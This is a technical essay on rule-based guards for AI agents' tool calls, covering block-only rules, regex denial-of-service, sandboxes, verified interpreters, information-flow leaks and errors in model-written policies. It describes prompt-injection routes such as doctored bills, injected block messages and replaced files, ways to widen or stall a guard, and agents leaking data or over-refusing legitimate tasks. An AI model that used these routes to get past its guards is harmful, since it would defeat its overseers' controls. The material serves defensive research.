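An interpreter limits what a rule can do to the computer. A separate restriction limits what it can do to the policy. Suppose that people write a set of rules H, that synthesised rules D₁, …, Dₙ can only block calls, and that a block always wins. Write A(H) for the calls that H allows and B(D) for the calls that D blocks. The guard then allows

```
A(H, D₁, …, Dₙ) = A(H) \ (B(D₁) ∪ … ∪ B(Dₙ))
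```

Adding another rule can only shrink this set:

```
A(H, D₁, …, Dₙ, Dₙ₊₁) ⊆ A(H, D₁, …, Dₙ) ⊆ A(H)
```

A call that passes with the new rule in place must have passed H and every earlier rule, so it would also have passed without the new rule. This is true whatever the rule contains and whoever wrote it, so even an attacker who wrote every synthesised rule could not get the guard to allow a call that H blocks. The result extends to whole runs if the guard's facts depend only on calls that actually ran.

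The worst a bad rule can do directly is thus to block work, but that can be serious. An agent might move an appointment by deleting the old calendar entry and creating a new one. If a rule blocks the second step, the user loses the appointment. An attacker might also aim for a rule that stops the agent from freezing a stolen card or reporting a suspicious email. Tests on recorded runs, such as those in MetaAct, can catch rules that block a lot of ordinary work, but may miss a rule that blocks one rare and important action.

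The message attached to a rule can also expose the agent to attack. Shi and colleagues' default message contains a rule-specific reason for the block and a request to try other tools or arguments. If an attacker influences the model that writes the reason, the reason could contain a new injection, such as the claim that a payee's account number has changed. The rules would still allow fewer calls than before, but the agent might now make a harmful call that they allow. A guard can avoid this by choosing from messages that people wrote in advance.

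### How a new rule can widen the policy

The guarantee no longer holds if the model can do more than add block rules. Suppose people have written two rules, one allowing payments to known payees and one blocking payments over 500. The landlord is a known payee, and account X belongs to a stranger.

| Power given to the model | What it does | Newly allowed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Add an allow rule | allows payments to account X | 100 to account X |
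| Replace a rule | changes the limit from 500 to 5,000 | 900 to the landlord |
| Rank a rule above others | puts "allow payments to the landlord" first, where the first match wins | 900 to the landlord |
| Edit the guard's lists | adds account X to the known payees | 100 to account X |

The new rule in the second row is a block rule, so checking that every synthesised rule has the verdict "block" isn't enough. The guard must either keep the old rules or compare the whole policy before and after the change, as Progent does. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates widened the policy and so required approval. A person could review that few, but the figure doesn't measure how well people would judge them.

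Rules that can only block actions work well for guards that learn from failed runs, because such guards add protection to an agent that already has the permissions it needs. They work less well for task policies, because people would have to grant broad permissions in advance, and a missing or weak block rule would leave those permissions in place.

### Patterns that take years to match

A rule that neither loops nor writes anything can still stall the guard. Suppose a model wants to check that a payment's subject consists only of words, and writes this regular expression:

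```
^(\w+\s?)*$
```

In this pattern, `\w+` matches one or more letters, digits or underscores, `\s?` matches an optional space, and `*` allows any number of repetitions. Because the space is optional, the matcher can divide a single word into groups in many ways. It can read "abc" as abc, ab + c, a + bc or a + b + c. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps, and a group may or may not end at each one, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide it.

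If the text is a word followed by an exclamation mark, none of the divisions works. A simple backtracking matcher, which tries one possibility after another, goes through all of them before it gives up. At ten million divisions per second, this takes:

| Letters before the "!" | Divisions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 524,288 | 0.05 seconds |
| 30 | about 537 million | 54 seconds |
| 40 | about 550 billion | 15 hours |
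| 50 | about 563 trillion | 1.8 years |

An attacker could exploit this without influencing the rule, by supplying the text through a doctored bill that asks the customer to use a certain payment reference. If the guard has a time limit and fails open, the payment goes through. If it fails closed, the attacker can only block the payment.

A linear-time matcher avoids this problem by reading the text once and recording, after each character, every position in the pattern that it could have reached. The pattern above has only a few positions, so matching 50 letters takes at most a few hundred steps. Google's RE2 library and Go's standard regular-expression package both work this way. They don't support some features, such as requiring a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part, but rules for tool calls rarely need these. Progent checks its regular expressions with a Python library that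 uses Python's backtracking matcher by default, so a pattern like the one above in a model-written policy could still cause the problem.

### Sandboxes, syntax allow-lists and proofs

Designers who want more expressive rules can still restrict what the rules do, for instance by running ordinary code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the host's files or network. The case for sandboxes is stronger for guards than for agents because a rule needs little from outside. It receives the tool call and some facts as text and returns one word. A sandboxed rule could add up the lines of an invoice but couldn't send the invoice anywhere.

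Speed is also not much of an objection to running the code in a virtual machine. Hugging Face lists one service whose virtual machines start from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds. An interpreter is far faster, but that delay is negligible compared with the seconds an agent's model may take to choose its next action.

Sandboxes tend to fail at the points where they connect to the host. Semantic Kernel could run model-written Python in isolated cloud containers, with a function on the host to copy files out of them. Microsoft found that its developers had accidentally offered this function to the model as a tool and let the model choose where on the host to save the file. An attacker could therefore get the model to write a harmful program inside the sandbox and copy it to a place where the host would later run it. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the function from the model's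 tools and adding a check on file locations. The results a sandbox returns can also be dangerous. Hugging Face warns that reading data in Python's pickle format can execute code, so its remote sandboxes return only JSON by default. A guard can be stricter and accept only "allow" or "block" as a result.

Another option is a syntax allow-list, where the guard parses the rule's code and executes it only if it contains nothing but permitted constructs. Microsoft's developers chose this for the repaired hotel filter, which permits comparisons, Boolean logic, arithmetic, fixed values and calls to a few safe functions. The filter also restricts which names and attributes the code can use.

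The repaired filter accepts little more than a restricted rule language would. But if developers overlook something, Python can run any construct that the faulty check lets through, whereas a small interpreter has no code for constructs outside its language. Permitted constructs can also cause trouble. For example, an allow-list that accepts all of Python's arithmetic accepts `9**9**9`, which evaluates to a number with about 370 million digits.

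Proving that code meets a contract, as in VeriGuard, addresses a different risk, that the code returns a wrong verdict. If the contract covers only the verdict, the function may still have side effects before it returns, so the guard needs a sandbox unless the verifier also rules those out.

For rules that fit a small language, an interpreter is the simplest of these choices and the easiest to check. For other rules, a sandbox that takes in text and returns one word seems safer than putting an interpreter for a large part of Python inside the guard, given the record of such interpreters.

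### What developers have proved about interpreters

All of these arguments assume that the interpreter works as intended. Cedar's developers wrote a model of its evaluator in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. They proved that evaluation always ends, that a matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule, and that the evaluator refuses any request that no rule permits. The argument for block-only rules depends on the result about forbid rules. The proofs don't cover the separate Rust evaluator that companies run, so the developers test it against the Lean model on large numbers of randomly generated policies and requests.

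In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) go further by proving theorems about the interpreter that actually runs. LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, labels every value as secret, untrusted, both or neither, and the interpreter carries these labels through each step of a computation.

This is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues examined CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model writes a plan as Python code and an interpreter tracks the source of each value. They found a leak of a kind known since the 1970s. A program of this kind sends an email only if a secret balance is high:

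```python
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, the program skips the change to `tmp`, so `tmp` stays public, `rich` becomes false but stays public, and no email goes out. Whether the email goes out reveals whether the balance is high, even though the last condition tests a public value, because the interpreter labels only the assignments it carries out. LLMbda avoids this leak because programs cannot reassign variables, and the result of a conditional takes on the condition's label whichever branch runs.

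CaMeL also retries failed plans in an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may leak one bit, as with the verdicts on the bank balance, and enough attempts can leak the whole secret.

The main theorem about LLMbda rules out such leaks within a program. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that they end with public output q. These are probabilities because the model's answers are random. The theorem guarantees a single function ω, with values adding up to at most 1, such that

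```
μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q)   and   μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q)   for every q
```

Suppose a program always outputs "yes" for a rich customer and "no" for a poor one. Then ω would have to be 1 for each output, for a total of 2, so the theorem rules out this program. But if the program always outputs "done" for one customer, and for the other outputs "done" half the time and otherwise never finishes, then ω("done") = 1 is enough. The theorem therefore does not rule out programs that leak information by whether they finish.

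To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as it depends on a secret. It therefore gives the same ω for both runs, and it produces each public output at least as often as the real interpreter does.

Models can write programs with loops in LLMbda, so it is not a restricted rule language. Its interpreter limits how many steps these programs can run. LLMbda is therefore evidence that an interpreter can be safe even if its language is powerful. However, the guarantee depends on people labelling data sources correctly and putting checks on sensitive tools, and the proofs don't cover the code that contacts the model over the network.

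Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, it completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 of 48 for CaMeL with its policies switched on. The LLMbda agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of the gap. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. But in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairings, the attack needed an action that a plan written in advance would never contain, so these pairings provide little evidence about the labels.

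In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. LLMbda has a command for marking untrusted data as trusted, and the model had used it on the file. The interpreter followed the program correctly. A model-written rule can also be wrong even if the interpreter applies it correctly. If a policy sets a limit of 500 and the model writes 5,000, a verified interpreter will allow a payment of 900.

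## Whether synthesised rules say what was meant

An interpreter cannot detect that a rule misstates the policy, so someone has to compare the two before the guard enforces the rule. Yu and colleagues counted the errors in their model's rules and measured the effect of leaving them in.

### From a policy sentence to a rule

Their compiler, NOMOS, has four passes, and only the second uses a model:

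1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A model proposes rules for the clauses, choosing conditions from the fixed vocabulary and naming the tools to guard. It goes through the policy five times, because its output varies even at its least random setting.
3. **Resolve.** Static checks repair or reject each candidate rule. A vote then keeps the combinations of rule type, condition and tool that most of the five runs produced.
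4. **Materialise.** A program writes out the remaining rules with their source clauses, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

The retail policy requires the agent to begin by authenticating the customer, using an email address or a name and postcode. The model turned this clause into a rule that blocked all tools while `user_not_authenticated` was true. The rule would have blocked even the two lookup tools that the agent uses to authenticate customers, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

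The checks in the third pass need only the candidate rule, the list of tools with their arguments, and two tables that a person prepares with the vocabulary. One table lists the tools that can clear each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads. In simplified form:

```
resolve(condition, tools):
    if the vocabulary lacks the condition:                     reject
    if only certain tools can clear the condition,
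       and this domain has none of them:                       reject
    if tools = all, and the condition is not a global one:     reject
    if the condition is a user's confirmation:
       keep only the tools that change data
    if the condition reads arguments:
       drop the tools that have none of those arguments
    drop the tools that can clear the condition
    if no tools remain:                                        reject
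```

Authentication is a global condition, so the candidate rule passes the check on "all". The next check looks for tools that can satisfy the condition, and it removes the two lookup tools from the rule. The repaired rule guards ten tools and still requires authentication before the agent can see or change an order.

The other checks also caught errors. On the airline policy, the model required a customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. It also proposed an authentication rule that would have blocked the airline domain's tools forever, because the domain has no tool that authenticates anyone. In five candidates, it attached a condition about travel insurance to the tool for changing flights, which has no argument that the condition could test.

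These checks examine one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass and still deadlock if each blocks a tool that the other needs. A program could detect this from the same tables. It would start with the tools that no rule guards, and mark the conditions they can clear and all conditions that don't depend on a tool. This unlocks more tools, which may clear more conditions, and the program repeats this until nothing changes. With m tools it needs at most m + 1 rounds, and any tool still locked at the end can never run.

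### What the checks found

The table gives Yu and colleagues' counts for the two policies, using a mid-sized open model that runs on a company's own computers.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocks a tool that would clear its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
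| Has a condition that no tool in the domain can clear | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools without a global condition | 11 | 2 |
| Total with structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Proposed in too few runs | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Most of the drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules, and from 53 to 5, comes from merging duplicates, since the model went through each policy five times. In every structural error, the model combined real tools and real conditions in ways that could not work. No candidate failed because it named a tool that doesn't exist.

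To measure what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues drew a separate set of candidates (69 for the airline and 46 for retail) and compiled them with different checks switched off. They counted a rule as inoperable if it blocked the only tools that could clear its condition, if no tool in the domain could clear it, or if the rule read an argument the guarded tool lacked. With no checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules were inoperable. With every check on, none were, which is close to true by definition because the three criteria match three of the checks.

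Voting did not remove all of these errors. When Yu and colleagues switched off only the check on arguments, three inoperable airline rules survived the vote. Voting removes mistakes that a model makes occasionally, but not those it makes every time.

A frontier model made some of the same errors. It proposed 91 candidates for the airline policy, and six of them read an argument that the tool lacked. Five of the six again involved the insurance clause, this time attached to the tool for changing baggage. The frontier model seems to have made fewer structural errors than the smaller one, but one of the 15 rules it finally produced required authentication for all 14 airline tools, so the guard would have refused every call. NOMOS repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, and those repeated checks removed the rule.

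After the checks, it made little measurable difference which model wrote the rules. Agents completed 47.6% of airline tasks under the smaller model's rules, 46.4% under the frontier model's and 42.8% under 16 rules written by hand. Only the gap between the smaller model's rules and the hand-written ones was statistically significant. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference, so Yu and colleagues do not claim that the three sets are equally good.

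### Replaying rules over recorded runs

Some wrong rules are structurally sound. During development, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom policy that required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule used a real condition and a real tool, and it passed every static check.

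A replay test exposed a rule attached to the wrong tool. The test applies the rules to recordings of an unguarded agent, using only runs in which the agent completed its task, and counts how many calls each rule would have refused on each tool. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, but none of the 44 calls to resume a customer's phone line. The right repair was therefore to detach it from the payment request tool and keep it on the tool that resumes the line.

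The test flags a pairing if it refuses at least 90% of these calls. No airline or retail pairing reached that level, although one refused 5 of 6 bookings. Most airline and retail refusals occurred because the unguarded agent made a second change after only one confirmation.

Yu and colleagues call the replay a screening result, not a certificate. A successful run can include calls that broke the policy, so a refusal in such a run may be correct. The recording also continues unchanged after a refusal, whereas a live agent could ask the customer for confirmation and try again. The recordings may also lack the calls that a rule covers. The unguarded agent never issued a compensation certificate in a successful airline run, so the replay did not test the rule on that tool.

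Another weakness of the test is that it detects only rules that refuse too much, so a rule that never applies will pass. The banking condition that read `recipient` where the email tool had `recipients` would have passed. Yu and colleagues found such rules with another static check, which replaces the condition with a broader one that can read the tool's arguments. In the Slack tests, this repair reduced the attacks that succeeded through an executed call from 15 of 105 to none. But it also changed the rules' meaning, and agents completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

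A replay over failed or attacked runs, as in MetaAct, would help to find rules that never apply.

### Rules that work and are still wrong

The basic-economy rule has a subtler error. It blocks every call to `update_reservation_flights` when the cabin is basic economy, but the agent uses the same tool to change the cabin, and another clause of the policy lets basic-economy customers upgrade while keeping their flights. Yu and colleagues examined 15 calls from successful runs that this rule would have blocked, and all 15 changed only the cabin. At least four should have gone through. A frontier model used for a second opinion flagged the other 11 for unrelated reasons, such as the payment method.

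Yu and colleagues made the same mistake in the 16 airline rules they wrote by hand to measure violations independently. One of those rules also blocks every use of this tool on a basic-economy booking. The comparison between the two sets therefore looked perfect, with the hand-written rules blocking all 228 calls that the compiled rules blocked. The shared error also slightly inflated the unguarded agent's violation rate, which would be 63.5% instead of 66.3% without the cabin changes.

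Other compiled rules were too weak. In the AgentDojo travel environment, one clause allows the agent to create a calendar event only with the title and participants that the user requested. NOMOS compiled it into a condition that holds if the user has asked for any change at all. One user had asked the agent to send an email, which met this condition, so the guard let an attacker's calendar event through. When Yu and colleagues compiled the policy again, the model produced a stricter condition that would have blocked the event. In the workspace environment, a clause forbids forwarding content to addresses the user has not named, but the compiled rule checks the message for links instead. Of the eleven rules for Slack, travel and workspace, three departed from their clauses in such ways, and the compiler had deliberately broadened another three.

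Sometimes the policy itself has no single meaning. Yu and colleagues gave 160 tool calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared its judgements with those of their hand-written rules. The sample contained a high share of violations, so the rate of agreement (about half) has little meaning in itself, but the reasons for the 77 disagreements are informative:

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
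| The model got a fact wrong | 30 |
| One "yes" might cover several announced changes, or only one | 24 |
| It was unclear what form the confirmation had to take | 19 |
| The hand-written rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

More than half of the disagreements were about how to read the confirmation clause. The confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the guard's refusals in airline service and 84% in retail. Some of the refused calls had no confirmation at all and would break the policy on any reading. The rest were refused because the people who programmed the confirmation condition had chosen the strict reading, and the compiled rule doesn't show that another reading was possible.

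Finally, a rule can be missing. The compiler produced candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the guard, 21 fell under two clauses for which it had no rule, one about where refunds may go and one against exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written rules had also missed violations of both clauses until the comparison with Claude revealed the problem. Checks on existing rules can't find a missing one, but a list of clauses that produced no rule would at least show a reviewer where to look.

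### Model-written rules in other languages

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. For household robots, 95.56% of the cases the rules flagged were really dangerous (precision), and the rules flagged 70.96% of all dangerous cases (recall). In other tests, o1's rules identified 87.26% of risky programs and prevented a self-driving car from breaking the law in 5 of 8 scenarios. Wang and colleagues' own rules had prevented violations in every driving scenario.

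Precision and recall can also be calculated for NOMOS, with the hand-written rules as the standard. For the airline, precision was 100% and recall was 97.4%. For retail, they were 96.2% and 80.5%. The tasks and standards differ too much to rank the two systems, and NOMOS's airline precision includes the shared basic-economy error. In both systems, however, model-written rules failed more often by missing something than by blocking something they should not.

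The best evidence on an established policy language comes from *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), in which a model translated 372 access rules from plain English into Rego. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, met style checks and passed tests on both requests it should allow and requests it should refuse. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the policies were correct.

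Some of the worst errors compile without complaint. Suppose a hospital's policy is that nurses may not change prescriptions. A model may translate this as:

```rego
default allow := false
```

This line looks strict, but it only sets the answer for requests that no other rule covers. If another rule allows all clinical staff to change prescriptions, nurses can change them too. The prohibition needs a rule of its own, which the software that enforces the policy must treat as overriding any permission:

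```rego
deny if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "change"
    input.resource == "prescription"
}
```

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe three more errors of this kind. Models drop qualifiers such as "for their team", turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, and leave out the default. Without one, a request that no rule covers gets an undefined answer, which some systems may treat as permission.

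Their alternative resembles a form. A model first breaks each policy into a decision, a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and a purpose. A program checks the values against the organisation's own list of permitted terms, and only then does a model write the Rego, using those terms. Further programs merge redundant rules, check the result and run generated tests. This process raised the share of correct policies to 50.3%, with larger gains on the types of policy where errors are most dangerous:

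| Correct handling of | Single prompt | Structured process |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Conditions about ownership | 40% | 100% |
| Conditions about status | 55.6% | 100% |

At 87.5%, one prohibition in eight was still wrong, although Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy write that their safeguards eliminated these failures. They acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove that a policy matches its author's intent. If the model leaves out a condition when it fills in the form, the generated tests may lack it too. The single-prompt model received no list of terms and no feedback, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the form itself.

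Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use one component to generate Cedar policies and another to criticise them. According to Yu and colleagues, the critic runs Cedar's analyser, which detects policies that can never apply and policies that conflict. The critic can therefore find many of the defects that NOMOS looks for and can examine several policies together. But the analyser's solver has only the formal policy to work with, so a consistent policy that blocks every cabin upgrade would pass.

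### Policies written as advice

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes SED, a system that also learns from failed runs but writes its policies in prose rather than a restricted language. After each run, a model reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, a model writes a policy with a name, a description, a scope, the signs to look for, the response to give and a note on the harm. Before a later task, the system selects up to three relevant policies, adds the more general policies above them, and puts them all in the agent's prompt. The agent has to interpret the policies itself, with no evaluator to apply them.

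SED has nothing equivalent to static checks or a replay. A new policy can influence the next run, and the system rewrites the policy later if its success rate is low. Success probably means only that a run was not harmful. If so, the success rate would not reveal excessive refusals, because a policy that made the agent refuse everything would score 100%.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, SED nevertheless reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 49.0% to 0.42% (four of 949 cases), and agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before. SED starts with no policies and learns during the test, and AgentDojo's standard attack always uses nearly the same message, so it may have learned to recognise later attacks from a few early successes.

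Le and colleagues also tested attackers that adapt to the defence, though these sought harmful answers rather than harmful tool calls. The defence cut one attack's success rate from 98% to 17.8% and another's from 50% to 7.8%. Storing past attacks without turning them into policies cut the first rate only to 42.3%, so writing general policies helped a lot.

Some of SED's policies did not do what was intended. The AgentHarm benchmark includes legitimate tasks with suspicious-looking steps, such as paying an investigator through a site on the anonymous Tor network. The judging model classified some of these tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies then blocked similar legitimate ones. The average score on legitimate tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. Le and colleagues also tried a fixed set of 14 policies learned only from harmful tasks, which lowered the score by about 2 points but raised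 wrongful refusals from none to 5.1%.

A correct policy can also fail because the agent doesn't follow it. Le and colleagues list this as one of SED's three main kinds of failure. In one run, an agent leaked a customer's details to an attacker's address despite a relevant policy in its prompt. An enforced rule against emailing addresses the user had not named would have stopped the leak.

### Fewer errors, or errors that are easier to find

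A narrow language does prevent some errors. Yu and colleagues report that their model stopped reversing policies once it could only choose from a list of blocking conditions. But the telecom rule shows that reversals can still happen, because a condition that is right for one tool can be wrong for another. "Block while a bill is overdue" is right for resuming a phone line but wrong for requesting payment.

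The structural defects suggest that a restricted language helps more with finding errors than with preventing them. NOMOS rules have no combinators and a short list of conditions, yet more than a third of the airline candidates were defective. The defects were easy to find because each check only compares lists of names. In Python, the authentication error could be a single line that blocks every tool until the customer has been authenticated. A good test would catch that too, but someone would have to write it, and rarer errors would need their own tests.

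A narrow language can also cause errors. A correct basic-economy rule needs two conditions, that the cabin is basic economy and that the flights are changing. The illustrative language from earlier could join them with `all`, but NOMOS would need one named condition that covers both. A model that can't express a clause exactly may choose the nearest available condition, and the resulting rule can pass every structural check.

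None of these experiments had the same model write the same policy in both a restricted language and ordinary code, so they cannot show which produces fewer errors overall. They do show that rules written in either can misstate the policy, and that finding these errors requires comparing the rules with the policy.

A narrow language makes it manageable for a person to compare each rule with the policy. The airline and retail rules together contain 40 rule-tool pairs, each with its source clause. But the people who wrote the reference rules knew the airline policy and still got the basic-economy clause wrong, so reading the rules is not enough. A reviewer should also look at actual calls that each rule would block. A list of 15 refused cabin upgrades would have made the basic-economy error much easier to see.

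## What a rule can enforce in principle

Even a rule that matches its author's intention exactly may be impossible to enforce, because it may depend on what the agent does later, on past events the guard did not record, or on facts the guard never receives. Computer scientists studied the first problem in ordinary programs long before anyone built guards for AI agents.

### Violations that show at a definite point

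Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A property is a policy that judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs. It is a safety property if every violation shows at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. If r[1..i] stands for the first i steps of a run r, then for a safety property P:

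```
if r violates P, then for some i
every run that begins with r[1..i] violates P
```

A monitor that never interferes with acceptable runs can stop a violating run only if the run reaches a point after which it can no longer turn out acceptable. Without such a point, the run could still turn out acceptable after each step, so the monitor must allow every step and therefore the violation.

| Policy | Safety property? | Reason |
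|---|---|---|
| Send no email to outsiders after reading a confidential file | yes | the violation happens at the email |
| Close every file you open | no | the agent could still close the file later |
| Never make a customer wait more than 60 seconds | yes, but a monitor can't enforce it | halting the agent does not stop the clock |
| Reveal nothing about a secret | no | one run is not enough to judge |

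The last policy is not even a property, because whether an email reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. The guard never observes that other run. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), an agent requests a department's total travel expenses, then the same total without one employee. A policy that permits only totals allows both requests, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals what that employee spent. Schneider points out that monitors can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property. FORGE does this by blocking every email that might depend on a secret, including harmless ones.

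Schneider describes safety properties with security automata, which are machines that change state as the program takes steps and reject any step for which they have no transition. His example, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, needs two states. The email policy from earlier needs two as well:

```
state "clean":   read a confidential file   → go to "exposed"
                 any other call             → stay
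state "exposed": email an outsider          → no transition, so block
                 any other call             → stay
```

### Monitors that alter actions

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning it preserves runs that already obey it.

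Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This requirement is not a safety property, because a confirmation could always come later. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding the payment back, telling the program that the payment went through, and releasing it when the program issues the confirmation. If no confirmation comes, the payment never happens.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable renewal property. A property is reasonable if doing nothing satisfies it and a program can decide whether any given finite run does. In a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. If all runs end, as an agent's tasks normally do, every property is a renewal property, so in theory edit automata can enforce every reasonable property.

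In practice, the monitor often cannot pretend that an action happened. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to really send the email. Inserting actions is easier for an agent's harness. If an agent finishes its task and leaves a file open, the harness can close the file.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to guards for AI agents. His gate must decide on each call before it runs, and it cannot take back a call it has allowed. Such a gate cannot enforce the payment policy. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which a confirmation would have followed, and if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. Ray proves that letting the gate substitute a different call does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

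His main theorem says exactly what such a gate can do. A deterministic gate can soundly and transparently enforce a policy that permits at least one run if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
- the gate's memory and predicates are enough to recognise which histories still obey it.

To enforce such a policy, the gate keeps track of the history and blocks any call that would make it unacceptable.

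The theorem assumes the predicates are correct. One of Ray's example policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Checking the list is simple, but evaluating the predicate "contains personal data" requires a judge, which can make mistakes. The gate then enforces the policy based on the judge's decisions, even when they are wrong.

### How much a guard has to remember

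The second condition gives a way to rank rule languages by what their guards can store. Each row of this table adds a policy that the previous row's guard can't enforce.

| Language | What the guard keeps | Policy it can now enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates on one call | nothing | no payment over 500 |
| Finite memory | one of a fixed number of states | no refund before a check of the refund policy |
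| Stored values | a state and a fixed number of values from earlier calls | refunds only to the account that paid |
| Recursive queries | every event and its links to earlier ones | no email to outsiders that depends on a confidential file through any chain of messages |

A guard with finite memory can enforce some policies that a guard without memory cannot. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tests this refund policy and three others: no changes to a file after a money-laundering check, at most two transfers, and a new confirmation before sending anything after reading untrusted content. For each policy, it constructs a violating run in which every call also occurs in a permitted run. A guard without memory therefore misses all four violations, while a finite automaton catches them.

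A guard whose only memory is a fixed number of states cannot always check that a refund goes to the account that paid if there are more possible accounts than states. Suppose the guard has 1,000 states, and the agent looks up which of 1,001 accounts made a payment. At least two of the accounts, X and Y, must leave the guard in the same state. The guard then gives the same verdict on a refund to X whether X or Y paid, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. A guard that stores the account number, as Sapien can, only has to compare it with the number of the account receiving the refund.

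**Recursive queries.** A guard with a fixed number of states and a fixed number of places to store message names cannot track which messages are secret once there are enough of them. Suppose several agents have exchanged 20 messages, any of which may contain secret information from the merger file, and a later email might depend on any one of them. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of secret messages. A guard with 10 states and three places can be in at most 10 × 21³ = 92,610 conditions, since each place holds one of 20 names or nothing. Two different sets must therefore leave it in the same condition. Some message is secret in one set and harmless in the other. If an email depends on that message, the guard will give the same verdict in both cases, and one of them will be wrong. Adding states or places raises the number of messages the guard can handle, but 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any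 fixed power of n. FORGE avoids this limit by keeping the whole graph of events.

Recursion is convenient here but not necessary, because a programmer could also solve this with a growing table that marks each message as secret or not.

The ranking is approximate. Plain Datalog has recursion but no arithmetic, so it can't add up transfers to enforce a daily limit, while a guard that keeps one running total can. Languages that call outside functions, such as AgentSpec, don't fit the ranking either.

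The agent's history may also lack the fact needed to apply a rule, even if the guard keeps all of it. For example, whether a customer can still change an order may depend on what the warehouse has done since the agent last checked. Kamath and colleagues therefore let Agent-C's rules read the current state of the tools as well as the record of calls.

### When no program can check the policy

A more expressive language can make rules harder to check in advance. One useful static check tests whether a policy is nontrivial, meaning that at least one sequence of calls would break it. This check could find prohibitions that never apply, like the email rule that read `recipient` when the tool's argument was `recipients`.

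Ray proves that this question becomes undecidable if a policy can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every policy. Two such counters, with a finite list of instructions, can simulate any computer program. For any program, one can therefore write a policy that simulates one step at each tool call and blocks the call at which the program would halt. This policy is nontrivial exactly if the program halts, so a checker that could tell whether any policy is nontrivial would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Enforcing the policy is still easy, because the guard only has to simulate one step per call.

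Ray also identifies a fragment in which the question stays decidable. Its main restrictions are:

- Counters only go up, and a rule may compare them with fixed numbers but not with each other.
- Rules may test stored values, such as account numbers, only for equality.
- If the guard keeps a separate counter for each recipient, a call may read and change only the counter of the recipient it names.

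Suppose a policy limits payments to 500 per recipient, in whole pounds. Once a total exceeds 500, its exact size no longer matters, so the checker has to cover only the totals 0 to 500 and "more than 500", which makes 502 cases. It has to cover only one recipient, because the policy applies the same limit to each recipient separately. In general, the check is in PSPACE, which means the memory it needs grows no faster than some power of the policy's length, although it may take exponential time.

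The fragment covers daily spending limits, authentication before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. Many organisations probably need little more for their tool-call policies. A daily limit requires a trusted clock, because an agent that could set the date could start a new allowance at any time.

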